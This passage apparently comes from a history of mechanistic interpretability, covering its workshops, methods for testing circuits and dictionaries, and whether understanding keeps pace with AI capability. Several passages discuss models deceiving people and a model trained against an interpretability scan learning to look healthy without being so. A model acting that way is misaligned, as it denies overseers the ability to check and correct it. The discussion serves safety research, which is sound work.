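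Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on interpretability, also worried that spring that time was short. He recorded a podcast a few hours before the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a six-month halt to training models more sophisticated than GPT-4. According to a summary of it, *The case for halting AI development*, he expected AGI much sooner than most AI safety researchers did. He argued that training a model merely to predict the next word had produced surprisingly complex abilities, and that current models were so inefficient that small improvements could have large effects. Both arguments concern the speed of AI development, but showing that interpretability was falling behind would also require measuring how fast interpretability was progressing.

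Tegmark still saw interpretability as part of the answer. In July he gave a short talk called "Keeping AI under control through mechanistic interpretability" at MIT's *The impact of chatGPT and other large language models on physics research* (2023). Tegmark (2026) later proposed, in a September lecture called *Neural network interpretability*, that AI systems export the algorithms they have learned into formally verified code, with the help of recent advances in AI-powered verification. People could then check the resulting program, which they cannot do with the network itself. This would work only for abilities that can be written as a program of manageable size, and Olah's car detector suggests that some may have no description much simpler than the weights.

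### Old results under new names

As the new community became more visible, NLP researchers complained on social media that it was repeating their work. Jacob Andreas of MIT wrote of "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper on controlling language models through their representations ignored about five years of research on the subject. Shauli Ravfogel made a similar complaint about a post on autoencoders and added that this was "not atypical".

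These posts are evidence of irritation and of some specific oversights, but they don't show how much work the newcomers duplicated. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected them, both come from the NLP side of the dispute. Activation patching, the field's standard causal test, is a better example because anyone can check the dates. In his 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year on locating and editing facts in GPT models. Two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. One used it to study gender bias in language models, and the other published its results in the proceedings of the third BlackboxNLP workshop, where researchers could have read about it two years before the paper Nanda credited.

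Nanda's classification caused further confusion. He counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but excluded the paper he credited with the technique, even though that paper used patching to find where a model stores facts. Belinkov co-wrote the paper.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that by 2024 people were using "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways, two describing the research and two describing the researchers. The table applies each meaning to the patching study from BlackboxNLP and to an imagined forum post, in which a member of the new community trains a probe but does not test whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

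| Meaning | What counts | Patching study, 2020 | Forum post with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms between a model's input and output, in its intermediate representations | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | Yes |
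| Broad cultural | Any AI interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

Under the narrow cultural meaning, the post counts as mechanistic and the study doesn't, even though only the study tested causes. Andreas said in 2024 that the label seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

Even people who wanted a technical definition could disagree about how to apply it. Some researchers now reserve the term for explanations that cover the complete path from a model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this rules out induction heads, because a complete explanation for the input "ABABA" would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting "B". Nanda's glossary, however, lists induction heads as an example of an end-to-end circuit. Both sides agree on what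 the heads do but disagree about how much of the rest of the computation an explanation must include, which affects any count of how much the field has explained.

### The case for a separate field

Nanda's glossary defines interpretability as the study of why AI systems do what they do, and reserves "mechanistic" for reverse engineering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) described the field's core hypothesis as the idea that models learn algorithms because they are useful for predicting text, but have no incentive to make them legible. Researchers therefore have to work them out "without tricking ourselves". Nanda did not base his case for a separate field mainly on methods, and Bereska and Gavves likewise single out the field's ambition and its strong motivation to make AI safe.

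Nanda also wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and standards of evidence. That culture included a willingness to discuss possible failure. *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, the write-up of a talk, warns that speakers feel pressure to make the subject look tidy and that "possibly the entire project is doomed".

The claim about aims has some merit, since a probe alone does not reveal the algorithm a model uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that work on induction heads went beyond earlier NLP research because it explained how pairs of heads interact instead of describing heads one at a time. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Taste and culture are weaker reasons to treat the field as separate, because nobody can use them to decide whether a given paper belongs to it. They also don't excuse missing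 earlier work.

Contact between the groups increased in 2023. Two studies from the new community appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One was Nanda's analysis of how a small network learns modular addition, which he had first published online. He said that revising it to suit academic interests and language took "a bunch of effort", but he hoped to interest more academics. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL venues, and that year's BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability to discuss the divide. Nanda conceded there that his community had tried to publish in general machine learning conferences but not in specialised NLP venues. ACL rules on preprints had put off some people in the community, which was used to posting results as soon as it had them. The ACL has since relaxed the rules.

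In slides for the 2024 BlackboxNLP workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended the workshop or the ACL conferences, despite the outreach. These researchers preferred general machine learning conferences and new workshops of their own, such as the *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that Barez, Chan and colleagues organized at ICML in July 2024.

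## The academic workshops of 2024 to 2026

The first workshop on mechanistic interpretability at an academic conference took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Some of its seven organisers had been prominent on the forums, including Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, and Lawrence Chan, who had co-written the 2023 post on whether to publish interpretability research. The others were Barez, Tegmark, Atticus Geiger, Kayo Yin and Mor Geva, a professor at Tel Aviv University. According to ICML, they wanted to bring together researchers from industry and academia, whose separate lines of work still used slightly different notation and terminology.

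The meeting was much more open than the previous year's MIT conference. Anyone with a ticket to ICML's workshops could attend, and only the evening social required an invitation. Researchers submitted more than 140 papers, and the organisers accepted 93. Reviewers did not know who had written the papers, which was a change for a community whose members were used to posting results under their own names and discussing them in the comments.

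David Bau of Northeastern University and Asma Ghandeharioun gave talks, as did Olah by video link. The panel included Geiger, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind and Saphra, whose critical history of the word "mechanistic" came out the same year.

### What the organisers asked for

In their call for papers, four years after *Zoom In*, the organisers treated the field's founding claims as open questions. They asked whether activations are sparse combinations of features, whether features are universal, and whether circuits and features are "even the right way to think about models". They also asked which tests of an explanation researchers should trust, and whether popular methods could produce convincing illusions that nobody had yet noticed. They pointed to recent evidence that editing a model's internals often has unintended side effects, especially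 in larger models.

Critics had accused the field of choosing toy tasks on which its methods happened to work. The organisers repeated the criticism and invited researchers to answer it by doing something useful, such as making a model less inclined to flatter its users. Ideally, they wanted cases where mechanistic interpretability beats simpler techniques in a "fair fight". One such technique is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on examples of the desired behaviour. They also welcomed rigorous negative results, and asked how the field could keep up with the most advanced models when most explanations still needed so much human labour.

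### The prize papers

The workshop gave three cash prizes, worth $1,750 in total, and two honourable mentions. Reviewers judged submissions on originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop's topics. Usefulness for safety was not a separate criterion, so the prizes are better evidence of what researchers admired than of what worked in practice.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* won first prize. It showed, in theory and in measurements on a language model, that when one concept falls under another (such as "dog" under "animal"), the direction that distinguishes the narrower concept is perpendicular to the direction for the broader one. *InversionView*, which took second place, found that researchers can work out what an activation stores by training a decoder to generate other inputs that produce nearly the same activation, then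 looking at what those inputs have in common.

The other three winners dealt with how to check the field's results. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, which received an honourable mention, argued that interventions such as activation patching miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same effect. It also argued that causal links in a network are often not transitive, meaning that A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C.

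#### Testing published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* won third prize. The circuit hypothesis is that a small part of a model, called a circuit, is mostly responsible for a given ability. Researchers had published many circuits by 2024, usually choosing for themselves what evidence to present. The paper set out three conditions for an ideal circuit and a statistical test for each.

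An ideal circuit would *preserve* the behaviour, meaning that it does the task as well as the whole model. To test this, researchers leave the circuit alone and overwrite the rest of the network's internal values, for instance with values from unrelated inputs. They then compare the circuit with the full model on each input. If the two are equally good, each should do better about half the time, so over 1,000 inputs the circuit would usually win between about 470 and 530 times. A circuit that won only 300 times would be missing something the model uses. One that won 700 times would also fail the test, because it would have left out parts that make the model worse at the task but still contribute to its behaviour.

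The circuit would also *localise* the behaviour, meaning that the rest of the model cannot do the task without it. To test this, researchers disable the circuit and check whether the remaining output still carries any information about the model's original performance. In the experiment mentioned earlier, a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance after researchers had silenced all its induction heads, which counts against localisation.

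Finally, the circuit would be *minimal*, with no connections that make no difference. Removing almost anything from a network changes its output slightly, so it is hard to decide how small an effect counts as none. The paper therefore added random connections to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of them. A connection that belongs in the circuit should have a larger effect than one added at random.

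Without the minimality condition, a "circuit" consisting of the entire model would qualify without explaining anything. It would meet the other two conditions because it preserves every behaviour and removing it leaves nothing to do the task.

The researchers applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two were synthetic, made by converting a written algorithm into a network's weights, so the correct circuit was known in advance. These two met the ideal conditions, while the four found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Because the tests gave the right answer where it was known, the shortfall in the other four is informative. The researchers who found those circuits may have missed some connections, which more careful work could fix. Alternatively, the abilities may not be confined to a small part of the network, which would count against the circuit hypothesis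 itself.

#### Checking features against a chessboard

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* received the other honourable mention. It addressed the problem that a sparse autoencoder can reach a low training loss and still miss the features the model uses. For a language model, nobody has a list of the correct features to compare with the autoencoder's dictionary.

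The researchers therefore turned to models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. Such a model is given only the moves, but keeping track of the board helps it predict legal ones. The researchers know the exact state of the board at every move, so they can check whether a statement such as "there is a knight on f3" is true. Chess has 768 basic statements of this kind, one for each combination of six kinds of piece, two colours and 64 squares, and a good dictionary ought to contain features for most of them.

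One of the paper's measures looks for the single best item for each fact. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the fact is true when the item is active) with recall (how often the item is active when the fact is true):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose 100 test positions have a knight on f3, and one dictionary item is active in 25 of them and nowhere else. Its precision is 100% and its recall 25%, so its F1 score is only 0.4. But if the dictionary had three more items like it, each covering a different 25 positions, the four together would identify the knight every time, even though each scores poorly alone. The paper's other measure accounts for this by testing how much of the board a person could reconstruct from the high-precision items that are active.

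The researchers also used these measures to try out a new training method. The usual penalty adds up the strengths of the active items, as a stand-in for counting them. The new method replaces that penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i^{\,p}$$

and gradually lowers *p* during training. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary penalty. As *p* approaches 0, every active item costs close to 1 regardless of its strength, so the sum comes to resemble a count. Training can thus begin with the easier problem and end near the one that researchers care about. Dictionaries trained this way did better on the older measures and on both new ones.

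Even so, the dictionaries recovered less of the board than simple probes trained to read the same facts. This result is more informative than the training loss because the probes show that the information was present in the activations, so the dictionaries had left something out. Olah's hope of ruling out deception by checking a complete list of features depends on dictionaries not leaving features out, or at least on researchers being able to tell when they do.

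A known answer sheet can be wrong, because people wrote it. In 2023 Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that an Othello-playing model tracks which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent, rather than which are black or white. A test based on colour would have penalised a dictionary for correctly finding what the model represents. Othello is simple enough for researchers to notice such a mistake, but it would be much harder to notice in a model of ordinary language.

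### New England and computer vision

On 19 August 2024, about three weeks after the Vienna workshop, researchers in and around Boston held a one-day workshop at Northeastern University. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) lists Bau and Tegmark as the senior organisers and particularly encourages submissions from graduate students in the region. Tegmark chaired a panel on how the field could help to keep AI safe. Bau chaired another on the state of the field. His panel included Belinkov, the BlackboxNLP founder who had complained about a year earlier that newcomers were ignoring previous research.

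The 21 posters that NEMI (2024) lists ranged in subject from how language models track people's beliefs to artificial agents that follow odour plumes. The title of one, "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", contradicted the common working assumption that each feature is a single direction in activation space.

The following year's programme focused more on the field itself. According to NEMI (2025), Lee Sharkey of the interpretability company Goodfire gave a keynote at the workshop on 22 August 2025, titled "Mech Interp: Where should we go from here?" Ekdeep Singh Lubana of Harvard spoke about how implicit assumptions formally constrain the field. Aaron Mueller of Boston University spoke about evaluating methods for finding features without starting from human concepts.

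The New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop moved to Boston University in August 2026, with more than 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees, a few of them from Britain and the Netherlands. Much of the discussion was about whether interpretability can be thought of as a science, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). A panel of professors considered what interpretability could do for the natural sciences and what it could learn from them. Other speakers discussed the geometry of language models' representations and automatic monitoring of the models' reasoning. The suggested topics had changed a little since 2025. NEMI (2026) dropped activation patching and scaling laws and added "actionable interp" and "interp for science", though neither year's list was meant to be exhaustive.

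Another group, led by Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT, wanted a workshop on interpreting vision models at CVPR, the main computer vision conference. In a proposal on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects, the group argued that interpretability researchers had largely moved on to language models and left a gap in work on vision. The field had begun with vision models, in which researchers found detectors for curves and dog heads, but the group knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a vision conference. It said that researchers motivated by safety work on large language models because safety concerns come up mostly in producing them. It expected the gap to matter more as developers built vision into the same products.

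They planned a practical tutorial, and their topics included removing bias from vision models and examining the models' internals for design flaws. Confirmed speakers included Bau, Antonio Torralba of MIT, Michal Irani of the Weizmann Institute and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI. Irani studies how the internal representations of vision models relate to activity in the human brain, which would have taken the comparison with neuroscience further than most language researchers take it.

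### San Diego and Seoul

ICML had no second edition of the Vienna workshop in 2025, but in July it hosted a related one called "Actionable Interpretability". The name refers to explanations that somebody can act on, for example to correct a model or decide whether to trust it. One attendee, who wrote *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science?* (2025), felt that the discussions had given far too little attention to whether experts could use the explanations.

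The mechanistic interpretability workshop returned on 7 December 2025 at NeurIPS in San Diego, another leading machine learning conference. More than 600 people attended. According to NeurIPS, the organisers now included Wiegreffe, the other author of *Mechanistic?*. Critics from the NLP side had joined the panel in 2024 and the organising committee in 2025, which suggests that the divide between the two communities had narrowed, at least among their better-known members. The organisers also asked reviewers to consider whether others could reproduce a paper's results, and recommended a service for sharing code anonymously (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025).

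The keynote speakers were Olah, Been Kim of Google DeepMind and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems. According to NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), the workshop's website still had pictures of InceptionV1's curve detectors, with a note for visitors who wondered what the "beautiful rainbow flower things" were. One researcher's blog post, *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), lists two favourite talks from the conference, Olah's account of Anthropic's interpretability work over the years and Kim's 15-minute summary of 15 years of research.

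The same researcher presented three papers at the workshop, two of which applied ideas from toy models. One concerned adversarial attacks, small, deliberate changes to an input that make a model give the wrong answer. When features overlap, as in the earlier example of three features stored in two dimensions, activating one disturbs the readings of the others. The paper found that attacks exploit this interference, and used it to explain why some classes are easier to attack than others and why an attack designed for one model often works on another. If that is right, superposition is a security problem as well as an obstacle to interpreting a network.

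The second paper studied how models arrange features when some of them tend to occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had mostly used features that occur independently, and got tidy shapes such as pentagons. With correlated features, the arrangement reflects their meaning, so related features form clusters and features with a natural order can form circles. Researchers had already seen both patterns in language models. The third paper introduced ContextBench, a set of tests for methods that generate fluent text to activate a chosen feature or bring out a chosen behaviour.

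NeurIPS also hosted a workshop on "cognitive interpretability" that day. Its organisers, including Pavlick and Lubana, wanted to describe the mental processes, so to speak, that lie between a model's behaviour and the workings of its individual parts. They borrowed their methods from cognitive science, where researchers have always had to infer such processes from behaviour.

The next meeting was in Seoul on 10 July 2026, again at ICML, organised by Lee, Nanda, Iván Arcuschin and three others. ICML's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) gave the gap between models' performance and people's understanding of them as the reason for the research. In Vienna, the organisers had listed the field's internal disagreements as topics for papers, but they built the Seoul programme around one disagreement. According to ICML, they wanted to encourage debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches",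 that is, between researchers who choose problems by their measurable use and those who still aim to explain a whole network. By then, researchers disagreed about whether to keep the goal set out in the founding texts, as well as how to reach it.

### Counting people and papers

The field almost certainly grew. It had no academic workshop of its own before 2024, and by 2026 a regional meeting in Boston drew nearly 300 people. But measuring how much it grew requires the same quantity at two dates, which is hard to get from the workshops. The best-known figure for Vienna is the number of submissions and for San Diego it is attendance, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

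The meetings had different submission rules, so their submissions are not comparable. The Vienna workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. The Seoul workshop welcomed papers already accepted to ICML's main conference, papers under review at NeurIPS and unpublished work (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). The New England workshop also took published work, and in its first year asked only for an abstract of up to 500 words. In 2025 its organisers announced their decisions three days after the deadline. The same research can therefore appear in several of these totals, and acceptance can mean anything from a double-blind review to a quick look at an abstract.

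Attendance has a different problem, since many of the people in the room do other work. An estimate of full-time researchers is a better measure of effort. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on taking models apart into components and testing what each one does. Its examples include Olah, Bau and Belinkov, so it counts both of the communities that once worked separately. It does not cover the whole field, because many researchers who study a model's internals are not trying to reverse-engineer it. Still, the San Diego workshop alone drew at least three times as many people as the upper estimate. Most of the difference is probably students, part-time researchers, people in neighbouring areas and people who were merely curious.

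Such an estimate also fits the rougher one from 80,000 Hours of potentially hundreds of people in 2025. By either estimate, the field is small by the standards of AI research but easily large enough for its members to check each other's results, which matters because much of the early work had little outside review. But doubling the number of researchers does not necessarily double how much of a model they explain, and they may explain less of the newest models than a smaller group did of older, simpler ones.

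The two honoured papers on testing come closer to measuring understanding. The test in one can show that a published circuit leaves out part of a behaviour, and the test in the other can show that a dictionary has missed part of a chessboard. Both tests work because the researchers fixed the behaviour or the board in advance and so knew what a complete account had to include. Nobody has written down the equivalent of the 768 facts about the chessboard for a language model in everyday use.

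## The argument that understanding is falling behind

The workshops' organisers could count papers and people, but nobody could tell them what share of a current language model the field had explained. Many researchers think the share is small and that the models are improving too fast for understanding to catch up in time. Their argument usually takes this form:

1. The best AI models become more capable at some rate.
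2. People's understanding of how the models work grows more slowly.
3. Beyond a certain level of capability, a model is safe to deploy only if people understand it to some minimum degree.
4. Developers will therefore reach that level of capability before anyone understands the models well enough.

Step 4 does not follow from growth rates alone, because it also depends on how far capability and understanding each have to go. Understanding could grow slowly and still be sufficient in time if it were already close to the minimum needed, or grow quickly and come too late if it started from almost nothing. The argument also assumes that developers will deploy a dangerously capable model once they have one, rather than wait.

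### Amodei's race

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable models and employs many of the people trying to explain them. He described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, by 2030 to 2035, interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, which he called an "MRI for AI". But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier.

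The early date was also Anthropic's official position. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this forecast and is sceptical of it. Anthropic also had a nearer goal, that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei did not define "most" or "problems", so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has met the goal.

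Amodei's case for step 3 rests largely on the risk that models will deceive people. Developers can look for deception by talking to a model, but he compared this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. Avoiding total ignorance is a much lower standard than having a reliable scan, and people already knew something about how these systems work in 2025, so he left open the minimum understanding that step 3 requires.

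Amodei was optimistic about the research. By April 2025, Anthropic could identify millions of concepts inside a language model and trace some of its steps from a question to an answer, which nobody could do a year earlier. It had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less. After finding a feature, researchers still have to work out what the model does with it.

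In a footnote he added that the scan is valuable as an independent check, like an exam whose questions the students have not seen. Keeping it independent makes the goal harder to reach. If developers train a model to do well on the scan, it may learn to look healthy without being healthy. Even using the results to adjust training gradually leaks information about the scan, so he advised against doing it too often.

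Barez and colleagues make a more general claim, without a timeline. They wrote in November 2026 that the interpretability gap risks widening as models scale, because capabilities grow faster than interpretability tools can. Their example of a tool that scales poorly is the cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and tracks features through several layers. Training one for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading models are far larger.

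The worry is older than either text. In February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) spent about ten minutes on the question "Is mechanistic interpretability fast enough?" The field has grown a great deal since then, and people are still asking the question.

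### Coverage, deadlines and use

People who say understanding is "behind" may mean any of several problems. One is a coverage gap, where researchers have explained only a small or shrinking share of a model's parts or behaviour. Barez and colleagues' interpretability gap is close to this. A coverage gap need not be dangerous. For example, nobody has explained most of what happens in a chess program's neural network, but the program does little harm.

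Amodei's main concern was that researchers would understand the models well enough only after developers had deployed them. Researchers could explain most of a model and still be too late if safety requires explaining nearly all of it, but they may be in time after explaining only a little if safety requires just one or two facts about the model.

The remaining problem is putting interpretability to use. Developers may have an explanation but not know how to make a model safer with it, or have a good tool but not run it before a release. Amodei conceded part of this, writing that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, there would still be a gap between theory and practical value.

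These problems call for different remedies. More researchers could improve coverage and more time could help with a deadline, but neither would do much about explanations that nobody uses. Evidence of one problem is weak evidence of another, because a tool that developers use every day may depend on understanding only a tiny part of the model, and an elegant account of a circuit may have no use.

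### Catching up and arriving late

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart coverage and deadlines can be. Suppose the newest model has a million parts and researchers have explained 10,000 of them, which is 1%. Each year the newest model has three times as many parts as the last, and the number of explained parts grows fourfold. After *t* years, coverage is

$$C(t) = 0.01 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t .$$

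| Year | Parts in the newest model | Explained parts | Coverage | Unexplained parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 990,000 |
| 2 | 9 million | 160,000 | 1.8% | 8.8 million |
| 4 | 81 million | 2.6 million | 3.2% | 78 million |
| 8 | 6.6 billion | 660 million | 10% | 5.9 billion |
| 16 | 43 trillion | 43 trillion | 99.8% | 97 billion |

Understanding grows faster than the models in this example, so step 2 of the argument is false, but the conclusion can still be true. Explaining the models fully takes ln 100 / ln(4/3), or about 16 years. If a dangerous model arrives in year 4, researchers will have explained about 3% of it.

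The last column also shows why informed people can disagree about whether the field is catching up. Coverage rises every year, but the number of unexplained parts also keeps rising for about 15 of the 16 years, so whether someone reports steady progress or a worsening problem depends on which measure they track.

If the number of explained parts grew twelvefold a year instead, coverage would quadruple annually. It would reach 4%, 16% and 64% after one, two and three years, and 100% after about 3.3 years, still too late for a deadline in year 2. The timing also depends on how much coverage is required. If 10% were enough, the slower programme would need 8 years and the faster one about 1.7.

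The example includes one generous assumption, that researchers can carry every explanation over to the next model. This would require universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Nobody knows the real growth rates. Barez and colleagues use their own invented example, in which an analysis covers 30% of a model's computations, and ask readers to assume that such a share can be measured. Experiments since 2023 have measured parts of the problem, but not for a whole model in everyday use.

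### How fast capability is growing

Capability is easier to measure, and recent measurements suggest that its growth has sped up since Amodei wrote his essay. A small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

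METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

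If AI is speeding up AI research, the faster research should produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that a naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal view. The extrapolation is little evidence of whether the compounding will continue, but if it does, even the faster programme in the invented example would finish too late.

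Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the benefit of reasoning training, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier, industry-wide acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed that the 2024 jump occurred at OpenAI and not at Anthropic, whose own jump came in late 2025 and was about the same size. On this reading, each company sped up once, and nothing is compounding yet.

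METR's other analysis concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It uses the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own unpublished code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as steep. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability of the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises at a rate of about 17% a year.

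gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another pseudonymous commentator, offered a mundane explanation for this bend as well. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released the accumulated improvements together in the spring. gw did not insist that this was right, only that METR should have considered it. With 13 models spread over four years, the recent slope probably depends on a handful of points. Both rival readings concern why capability sped up and how long it will continue to do so. Neither implies that it has slowed to the pace of 2023.

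### Size is a poor measure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, rather than larger models, had accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated.

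Estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and tests from different years on one scale, estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. This implies that a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year, compared with an older figure of 3. The newer estimate includes improvements made after pretraining, which the older figure mostly left out.

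Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Even combined scores depend on what goes into them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures and none on the fourth, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

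This weakens the usual explanation of why understanding must fall behind, which is that models keep getting bigger and the tools cannot keep up. If developers can double a model's capability without adding weights, the model researchers study at least stays the same size. It may be no easier to understand, though, because the same weights would support more capabilities, perhaps with more overlap between features. Reasoning models also produce long chains of text before they answer, and Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token at a time.

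It also leaves step 2 without a clear meaning. Capability is measured in points on an index and understanding, at best, in features or circuits explained, so saying that one grows "more slowly" is a little like saying that a child's height grows more slowly than their vocabulary. The deadline version of the argument avoids this problem because it compares two dates. Someone can forecast when a model will be able to do a specified dangerous thing and when a method will pass a specified test, and later check both forecasts.

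### Whether there is a short explanation to find

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more strongly, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the field is unlikely to succeed at any speed, because language models are complex systems with countless weak connections between huge numbers of parts. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often can't explain their own decisions either, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

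Hendrycks and Hiscott's central argument is about the length of explanations. Researchers want an explanation of an advanced model that is short enough for a person to grasp, but the model's weights fill terabytes. Reducing its behaviour to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte would mean compressing it by a factor of a billion, which Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt anyone could do. If somebody could, they suggest, developers would not have needed such a large model. They quote a similar remark from 2018 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

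A shorter account would also tend to leave out the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that risks often arise in these situations.

Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is too strict. Nobody can hold an operating system's source code in mind, but programmers understand it well enough to repair it because they can look up the part they need and ignore most of the rest. A full account of a language model could be enormous and still be useful if it were organised in a similar way. It is not yet known whether it would be. Olah hoped that networks divide into modules, but he described this as a guess.

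A network with many weights can still follow a short rule. Nanda studied a small network that used many thousands of weights to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, which can be stated in one line. Hinton's pedestrian example is at the other extreme. A language model presumably contains computations of both kinds, but nobody knows in what proportion.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Olah worried about rarely active features for the same reason. If some share of a model cannot be usefully explained, there is a limit to how much of it researchers can understand, and faster research would only reach that limit sooner. This would rule out a promise that a model will never deceive anyone, but it would matter much less in a search for a known kind of fault.

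Hendrycks and Hiscott still support studying the insides of models. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them. In support, they mention that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. The disagreement is about which level to study, and Olah's example of the gas law, which fails when the gas condenses, suggests why the lower level might still matter.

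The two levels may not be so separate in practice. A reader who responded to the essay described a study of a 3-billion-parameter model further trained on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of the 15 features specific to that training in one layer, 13 had almost no effect on the model's predictions when removed, the kind of failure Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. But when the researchers grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The researchers had used bottom-up tools to find the kind of patterns that top-down researchers look for.

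### How much understanding is enough

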